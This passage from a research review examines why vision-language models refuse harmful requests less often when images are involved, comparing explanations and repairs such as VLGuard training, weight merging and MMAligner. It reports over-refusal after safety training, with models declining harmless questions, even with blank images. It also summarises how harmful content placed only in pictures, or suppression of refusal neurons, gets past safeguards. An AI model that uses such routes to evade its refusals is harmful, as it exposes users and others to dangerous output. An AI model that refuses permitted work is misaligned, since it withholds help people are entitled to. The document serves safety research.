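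Suppressing these neurons cut Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals of direct harmful requests from 93% to 6%, but cut Qwen3.5-9B's only from 98.3% to 90.3%. In some models, suppression mostly removed stock phrases such as "I cannot", and they still declined in other words. We would expect this if refusal in those models did not depend on a standard opening. But the search may also have missed more of the relevant neurons in some models than in others.

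### Models trained on images and text together

If adding images to a finished language model causes the loss, models that learn from images and text together should avoid it. Li and colleagues tested four models that their developers describe as multimodal from the start. Each received 472 harmful requests as text alone, with a blank image, and with a harmful picture. In two other versions, the typed question was neutral and the harmful content appeared only in the picture, either as a scene or as written words. The table shows the percentage of requests the models refused.

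| Model | Harmful text alone | With blank image | With harmful picture | Harm only in scene | Harm only in written picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 71.8 | 67.8 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

Adding a picture made little difference to how often three of the four jointly trained models refused when the text stated the harm. All four refused less often when only the scene revealed the harm, two of them much less often. They refused 61% of the harmful scenes on average, compared with 68% for the six models whose developers had added images to an existing language model, so joint training gave no clear advantage on this test.

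Forgetting is a poor explanation for these failures, since the models still refuse the same requests when given as text. A general shift caused by adding a picture is also unlikely, because the models refuse many more requests when they are written inside a picture than when they are shown as scenes. The models may recognise harm less reliably in scenes, or their safety training may have included too few scenes.

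The two versions of Qwen3.5-9B differ by about one point on harmful text but by 43 points on harmful scenes, which makes it even harder to attribute the results to joint training. Something about the reasoning version, or how its developers trained it, must matter more here than whether the original model learned images and text together.

These models seem to use some of the same neurons for text and pictures. Suppressing the neurons that Li and colleagues found with text also reduced refusals of harmful scenes, by 33 points in Qwen3.5-9B, 9 in its reasoning version and 26 in Gemma. It had no effect in GLM, which rarely refused the scenes anyway. The same search with pictures found at most nine neurons in any of the ten models, and suppressing them had no consistent effect on new pictures.

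Li and colleagues conclude that safety is concentrated for text and diffuse for pictures. Their neuron results support this better than their analysis of directions among hidden states. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing five text directions had most of the effect of removing 100, but removing all 100 lowered refusals by only seven points. The 100 directions therefore account for little of the model's refusal behaviour, and the result does not show that the rest is equally concentrated.

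"Multimodal from the start" is an imprecise label. Developers may begin with a pretrained language model and add images partway through pretraining, or train on images from the beginning but use mostly text in safety training. A proper test would train two models on the same data, one with images throughout and one with images added after safety training.

### Confounds

Several other differences between models and tests could produce the patterns that the explanations predict.

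**Weakly aligned backbones.** A model that refuses few text requests has little safety to lose. *Text2VLM* (2025), which converts text datasets into requests with pictures, found that the open models LLaVA and VILA refused poorly on several datasets even before the conversion. A small safety gap in such a model would be weak evidence that images are safe. Testing only requests that the backbone refuses would probably exaggerate the loss, because some of those refusals will have happened by chance and the rate would tend to fall on a second test even without any training. Researchers can avoid this by using a separate group of models to choose the requests.

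Unsafe examples in the vision-language data can cause forgetting unrelated to images. Filtering removes many of them, but training on harmless text can also weaken refusals. The four-cell comparison therefore needs another control, a copy of the backbone trained for the same number of steps on harmless text. If that copy lost as much text safety as the vision-language model, the cause would be further training in general.

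**Judges and choice of test.** *MSTS* (2025), a set of 400 image requests with text equivalents, reports unsafe rates for MiniCPM-2.6 of 2.5% on text and 7.3% with images, based on human labels. Lee and colleagues, using Llama-Guard as the judge, report 56.1% and 91.7% for the same model on their benchmarks. The gap between the two studies is larger than the gap between text and images in either one. Lee and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of how they counted refusals of harmless questions, saying in one place that they used keywords and in another that they used GPT-4.

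**Misunderstood requests.** A model can also seem safe because it misunderstood the request. In *MSTS*, 9.0% of MiniCPM's responses to image requests were safe only by accident, compared with 2.3% for text requests. Counting these responses as safe makes the safety gap between image and text requests look smaller than it is. This matters most for the missing cell, because a backbone that has never trained with images is most likely to misunderstand them.

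The picture version of a request may not match the text version, because it may state the harm less directly or ask for a different kind of answer. Xiao and colleagues found that explicit wording moves a request towards refusal even when the picture and the intent stay the same. The type of task can matter as much. Before extra safety training, the refusal rate on one benchmark in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* was 78.0% for questions about pictures and 9.7% for requests to locate something in them. The cleanest four-cell comparison would keep the typed request word for word and add an irrelevant picture. Harmful pictures need a separate comparison, with captions that state no more than the picture shows.

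Detecting the interaction takes many requests because it combines four rates, which makes its margin of error about twice that of a single rate. With 500 requests in each cell and all four rates near 50%, the 95% margin is about 4 points for each rate and 9 for the interaction. Using the same requests in every cell usually narrows the interaction's margin, but a study with 100 requests per cell could still easily miss an interaction of 15 points.

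## What each explanation implies for fixes

Developers often try to fix a model before anyone knows why it became unsafe. But every fix is based on an assumption about the cause, and a poorly chosen fix can leave the problem unsolved or make the model refuse harmless requests.

If shallow alignment is the main problem, developers can deepen the backbone's safety training before they add images. The most direct way is to train it on Qi and colleagues' recovery examples, in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. If vision-language training causes forgetting, developers can freeze the weights that matter most for safety, replay refusal examples during that training, or merge the resulting weights with those of a safer model. If unfamiliar inputs are the problem, they can bring image inputs closer to text inputs or train on safety examples that include images.

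### Safety examples with pictures

The VLGuard training set has 2,000 images, 977 of them harmful. Each harmful image comes with one instruction, and each harmless image with one safe and one harmful instruction, which makes about 3,000 examples. After LLaVA-7B's vision-language training, Zong and colleagues trained it further on these and 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples. The further training took less than an hour on two A100 chips.

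| Requests | Answered before (%) | Answered after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, harmless picture (VLGuard) | 87.46 | 0.90 |
| Harmful picture (VLGuard) | 72.62 | 0.23 |
| FigStep | 90.40 | 0.00 |
| Harmful text (AdvBench) | 6.45 | 0.00 |
| Harmful text, with an instruction to open with agreement | 78.27 | 13.08 |
| Harmless text that sounds unsafe (XSTest) | 91.20 | 80.80 |

The fifth row shows that the training did more than undo forgetting. The backbone, Vicuna, answered 69.42% of those requests before it had seen any images, so the repaired model is much safer on them than Vicuna was. *Safety Mirage* found that part of what VLGuard teaches is to refuse requests that open with certain words.

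Without the ordinary examples, the model answered only 41.6% of XSTest's harmless questions. Replacing them with 5,000 text-only examples worked just as well, so the examples that kept the model helpful did not need to include pictures.

Safety fine-tuning had worse side effects in newer models. In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B on VLGuard, and both stopped giving unsafe answers on FigStep. They also tested on MSSBench, which pairs the same innocent question with two pictures, one of which makes the situation dangerous. Qwen2-VL's accuracy rose from 4.98% to 62.07% in dangerous situations but fell from 99.23% to 64.37% in safe ones.

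After the training, both models were more cautious in dangerous and safe situations alike, and there is no sign that either became better at telling the two apart. If a cautious answer counts as detecting danger, d′, the measure used earlier to separate willingness from judgement, fell from 0.78 to 0.68 for Qwen2-VL and from 0.84 to 0.60 for InternVL2.5. The pre-training values are imprecise because the models were almost never cautious before the safety training.

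Training had partly taught the models to treat any picture as a reason to refuse. The repaired Qwen2-VL refused 17.6% of the harmless questions as text alone, 32.6% with the related picture and 42.2% with a blank white image. For InternVL2.5, the figures were 38.0%, 42.5% and 48.7%. Its high refusal rate on text suggests that it was also too cautious in general.

Ding and colleagues also replaced VLGuard's stock refusals with short explanations of the danger. This brought Qwen2-VL's accuracy in safe situations back to 91.19%, and its score on a multi-image ability test, which had fallen from 62.90% to 45.79%, recovered to 61.75%. But accuracy in dangerous situations dropped to 22.99%, which gives a d′ of 0.61. The explanations made the model treat fewer situations as dangerous, but did not make it better at telling dangerous situations from safe ones.

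### Results on current models

VLGuard had an even stronger effect on a current reasoning model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* cites results from Rong and colleagues (2026) on MOSSBench, a test of excessive caution. The model refused 21% of harmless requests before VLGuard training and 95% afterwards. Training it instead on Think-in-Safety, a dataset with safety reasoning, raised the rate to 64%.

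Current models also have less to gain from extra training. *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of safe responses on eight image benchmarks. Before any extra training, Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 71.5%, InternVL3.5-8B 80.8% and Qwen3-VL-8B 92.0%. Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL on the preferred answers from the paper's own dataset lowered its average slightly, to 90.5%.

Their full method addresses recognition more directly. It uses 10,115 pairs of pictures in which the question stays the same but only one picture makes it unsafe. For an answer y that suits picture m but not picture m′, part of the training minimises

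−ln σ(β[r(y; m, q) − r(y; m′, q)]),

where q is the question, r measures how much training has raised the answer's log probability, and σ and β play the same roles as in Qi and colleagues' penalty on changes to opening words. A model cannot do well on this by refusing every picture, because for half the pairs the suitable answer is a helpful one. Combined with ordinary preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers, the method raised Qwen3-VL's average to 96.4%. More than half of that gain came from one benchmark of deliberate attacks, on which the model had been only 60% safe.

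The high starting scores depend on the judge. Wu and colleagues rated 98.2% of Qwen3-VL-8B's responses on SIUO as safe, while Xiao and colleagues found 46.7% of that model's responses to the same benchmark unsafe. A developer who relied on the first figure would see little need for a fix.

*When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) reports that training on three safety datasets, including VLGuard, brought little improvement on SaLAD, a stricter benchmark of everyday risks. The only dataset that helped every model raised Qwen2.5-VL's performance by about 1%. Models trained on VLGuard often gave only a refusal, while those trained on Ding and colleagues' multi-image examples avoided refusing but missed the risk.

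### Safety training afterwards, and merging

Lee and colleagues found the same trade-off with Llama-2-Chat. Training on VLGuard after vision-language training cut the unsafe rate to 0.7%, but the model then refused 73.2% of XSTest's harmless questions. The original Llama-2-Chat had refused nearly as many, so VLGuard training mostly restored its earlier overcaution. Vicuna's refusal rate on the harmless questions, however, rose from 27.3% before vision-language training to 92.8% after VLGuard training.

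The repaired Llama model's average on three picture tests fell from 64.3% to 42.3%, almost entirely because its score on one of them, MME, dropped from 61.2% to 2.0%. MME's questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The model was probably refusing or answering in the wrong format rather than failing to interpret the pictures.

To ease the trade-off, they averaged the weights of this safe but unhelpful model with those of a second model, which they had trained further on conversations about pictures:

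merged weights = 0.4 × safe model + 0.6 × helpful model.

Both models started from the same vision-language model, so the merged model keeps 40% of the changes from safety training and 60% of those from conversation training. Its unsafe rate was 0.31% on text and 0.72% on images, and its average on the picture tests was 61.6%. With Vicuna, merging cut refusals of harmless questions from 92.8% to 31.1% and kept unsafe rates at about 1%, but ability recovered only from 39.9% to 49.4%, compared with 61.1% before safety training.

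Two-fifths of the safety update was evidently enough, which suggests that the full update was much stronger than necessary. A useful control would be to scale down that update without adding the conversation weights. This might work just as well and would need only one extra model.

This version of merging does not test the forgetting explanation. Neither merged model was the original backbone, so the safety came from new training with pictures. Averaging the vision-language model with its original backbone would be a better test, because any refusals that returned would have to come from the old weights.

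### Moving pictures across the refusal boundary

Zhang and colleagues built MMAligner on the assumption that pictures leave harmful requests on the wrong side of the refusal boundary. They trained each model on 200 pairs from MM-SafetyBench, without giving it any refusals to copy. Let δ be a request's distance past the boundary, negative if it falls short. For harmful requests with pictures, the training minimises the average of

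0.5 × ln(1 + e^(−δ)) + 0.05 × max(0, δ)².

The first term pushes requests over the boundary and the second stops them from going far beyond it. A request 3 units short of the boundary has a loss of about 1.5, and one 3 units past it has a loss of about 0.5. The loss is lowest, at about 0.2, just over one unit past the boundary. Further terms penalise any change to the hidden states of harmless requests.

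After training, the average refusal rate on harmful picture requests across four models rose from 38.1% to 99.8%, while average scores on two ability tests fell by 1.1% and 1.6%. The models also refused at least 99.8% of VLGuard's harmful requests, although none of the training examples came from VLGuard. No model refused more than 3.33% of harmless requests, but the refusal rates on that test are all multiples of one-sixtieth, so it was probably very small. Harmless requests on sensitive subjects would be a harder test.

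On SaLAD, the average refusal rate rose from 23.75% to 75%. This is weaker evidence of success than it looks, because simply refusing is often a poor response to an everyday risk.

MMAligner changes the backbone's weights as well as moving hidden states, so its success does not identify input shift as the cause. In one of the comparison methods, Zhang and colleagues froze the backbone and the image encoder and trained only the connector between them, on the same 200 examples with refusals as answers. The average refusal rate reached 70.75%, slightly above the 67.26% from ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Since the backbone did not change, this repair cannot have worked by restoring backbone weights that vision-language training had altered.

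It may still have taught the projector to send a general signal to refuse. In LLaVA, refusals rose from 25% to 60%, but the share of responses that a second judge rated harmless stayed at 61%. The new refusals mostly replaced answers that were already harmless. The other three models gave fewer harmful answers, but average scores on one ability test fell by about 10%.

The most useful result for the forgetting explanation came when Zhang and colleagues trained the repaired models for five passes over 1,000 ordinary LLaVA examples. Refusals fell from 99.8% to 83.0% in models repaired with MMAligner. They fell from 100% to 40.3%, close to the rate with no repair, in models repaired with another method that had taught them to refuse harmful and harmless prompts alike. Ordinary vision-language data can therefore reduce refusals of picture requests as well as text requests, so developers should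 retest safety after any later training.

### Does text-only safety training reach images?

Text is cheaper to collect and faster to train on than images, so developers would save money and time if text-only safety training also protected against harmful requests that include images. The input-shift explanation seems to predict that it won't. Published results range from almost complete success to almost complete failure.

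| Study and model | Text-only method | Image test | Unsafe before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unlearning | Jailbreak in Pieces | 75.69 → 7.52 |
| Hu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Fine-tuning | VLSafe | 74.68 → 0.36 |
| Ding and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-13B | Fine-tuning | FigStep | 50.00 → 3.60 |
| Ding and colleagues, InternVL2.5-8B | Fine-tuning | FigStep | 38.80 → 30.60 |
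| Lee and colleagues, Tulu-2 with images | Preference training | Three benchmarks | 95.4 → 90.8 |
| Zong and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Fine-tuning | Harmful requests with harmless pictures | 87.46 → 85.13 |

The first row comes from Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*. Their unlearning method changes only the language model and minimises

−0.5 × L_harm + L_refuse + L_keep.

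L_harm is the model's error in predicting harmful answers, so the minus sign makes those answers less likely. L_refuse is the model's error in predicting a refusal, and L_keep measures how far the model's answers to ordinary questions have moved from those of the original model.

The strength of the training explains much of the contrast with Lee and colleagues' results. After unlearning, a keyword count found refusals in 96% of responses to new harmful text requests. Lee and colleagues' preference training used closely related text data, but it reduced unsafe answers to harmful text requests only from 64.7% to 40.9%. A method that works only moderately on text cannot be expected to work well on images. The training cut the odds of an unsafe answer by similar factors, 2.6 on text and 2.1 on images, but the unsafe rate on images started so high that it fell by fewer than five percentage points.

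Unlearning may also deepen alignment. L_harm covers every token of a harmful answer, so the model learns to avoid harmful continuations as well as openings. Chakraborty and colleagues give an example in which the unlearned model began to comply with a request that included a picture, then declined. If a picture mainly disturbs the opening, training on the rest of the answer should help even if the training data contains no pictures.

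The results of text-only training also depend on whether a benchmark puts the harm in the words or the picture. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, had a judge rate requests with and without their pictures. In VLSafe, 91.35% were harmful with the picture, and 91.08% were harmful both with the picture and as text alone, so a model can pass such a test by reading only the words. On VLSBench, where the words are neutral, text-only training did worse than training with pictures. This probably explains why Lee and colleagues' text-only training left the unsafe rate on SIUO unchanged at 91.0%.

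This cannot fully explain Chakraborty and colleagues' result, because many of the requests in Jailbreak in Pieces are harmful only because of the picture. Unlearning may have left the model generally unable to help. When Hu and colleagues repeated the method, LLaVA produced repetitive text and scored zero on two ability tests. But Chakraborty and colleagues had found no loss of accuracy on questions about pictures (68.5%, compared with 68.2% before), so the two versions may have used different settings. Text-only training can also work without this kind of damage. Hu and colleagues' plain fine-tuning made LLaVA safe on VLSafe and left its score on MMStar, another ability test, at 33.7%.

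Zong and colleagues' failed fix is the hardest result to reconcile with the rest. Training with text-only refusals removed every unsafe answer on AdvBench, yet the model still answered 85% of harmful requests that came with harmless pictures. Part of that figure may be judging error, since many of the VLGuard responses counted as unsafe were probably harmless. The training mix may also have contributed. It combined the refusals with 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples, so the pictures came with helpful answers, and the model could have learned to refuse only when there was no picture.

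The successes rule out a strict version of input shift, in which text safety training has no effect on requests with pictures. D'Incà and colleagues found similar transfer without any training, using text-derived refusal directions that worked on both images and video. But a limited shift is compatible with both success and failure. Suppose a model refuses anything at position 3 or above, harmful text lies at 5, and adding a picture lowers a request by 2.5. If more text training moves harmful text to 7, the same request with a picture lies at 4.5 and the model refuses it. If the training moves harmful text only to 5.3, the request with a picture lies at 2.8 and the model still answers.

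In Chakraborty and colleagues' comparison, refusal training on FigStep alone, which has a single format, lowered the unsafe rate only to 61.11%. Training on a more varied set of harmful picture requests lowered it to 7.86%, about as far as text-only unlearning did. These results support the conclusion that varied text is better than a narrow set of pictures, but they do not show that pictures are unnecessary. Text-only unlearning was faster, taking about 2 hours compared with about 14 for the methods with pictures.

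### What a successful repair can show

Training on safety examples that include images should help under all three explanations. If alignment is shallow, the examples retrain the first words of the model's responses. If the model has forgotten how to refuse, they teach it again. If the problem is unfamiliar inputs, they widen the range of inputs that trigger refusal. VLGuard's success with such examples is therefore almost no help in choosing between the explanations, however large the improvement.

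Researchers learn more from a failed fix when the failure is much more likely under one explanation than another. Suppose a text-only fix would fail to keep a model safe on requests with pictures 80% of the time if input shift were the cause, and 20% of the time if forgetting were. A failure would then multiply the odds of input shift over forgetting by four. If a fix using picture examples would succeed 95% of the time under either explanation, its success would not change the odds.

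The most telling failure would be a model that, after a text-only repair, refuses almost all harmful text but still complies when the same text comes with an irrelevant picture. Forgetting that also affects text could not explain this. Zong and colleagues found something close to this, but their text and picture requests were different. When training on picture examples removes failures on FigStep but not on MSSBench or SaLAD, the remaining problem is more likely to be recognising danger than refusing.

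Before choosing a remedy, developers should also check whether pictures make their model refuse more or less often. Li and colleagues found that a harmful picture lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusals of harmful text from 90.7% to 76.9%, whereas any picture raised Qwen3-VL-2B's from 85.6% to between 88% and 99%. Qwen3-VL-2B also refused 42% of harmless questions that came with a harmful picture, and training it on more refusal examples would probably make this worse.

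| Remedy | Cause assumed | Evidence | Cost | Measure first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples for the backbone | Shallow alignment | Unsafe rate after a harmful opening fell from 42.1% to 2.8% on text; effect on images unknown | About 2 points of general usefulness | Does the backbone return to refusing after a harmful opening? |
| Text-only unlearning | Shallow alignment or forgetting | 75.69% → 7.52% unsafe on one image test | Disputed: no loss on picture questions, or severe damage | Unsafe rate on text, compared with the backbone |
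| Freezing layers 6 to 14 | Forgetting | 58.6% → 41.3% unsafe on text, 97.3% → 91.5% on images | None on picture questions | The same text requests before and after vision-language training |
| Mixing in image refusals during training | Forgetting or input shift | 3.1% unsafe on images, but 44.8% on text | Almost none | Text and image safety separately |
| Merging with a safety-trained model | Forgetting | Unsafe rates of about 1% or less on text and images | 3 points of ability for Llama-2, 12 for Vicuna | Does a smaller safety update work as well? |
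| VLGuard after training | Any of the three | 87.46% → 0.90% unsafe | Refusals of harmless requests rose from 21% to 95% in one current model | Harmless questions as text, with a blank image and with a related picture |
| Penalty on the modality gap | Input shift | 68.3% → 52.0% unsafe on HADES | About 1 point of ability | The same harmful text with and without an irrelevant picture |
| MMAligner | Input shift | 38.1% → 99.8% refused | Under 2% of ability; little evidence on sensitive harmless requests | Does the model refuse the same requests as text? |
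| Paired safe and unsafe pictures | Weak recognition of harm | 92.0% → 96.4% safe for Qwen3-VL-8B | Needs a large set of edited pictures | Accuracy when only the picture changes |
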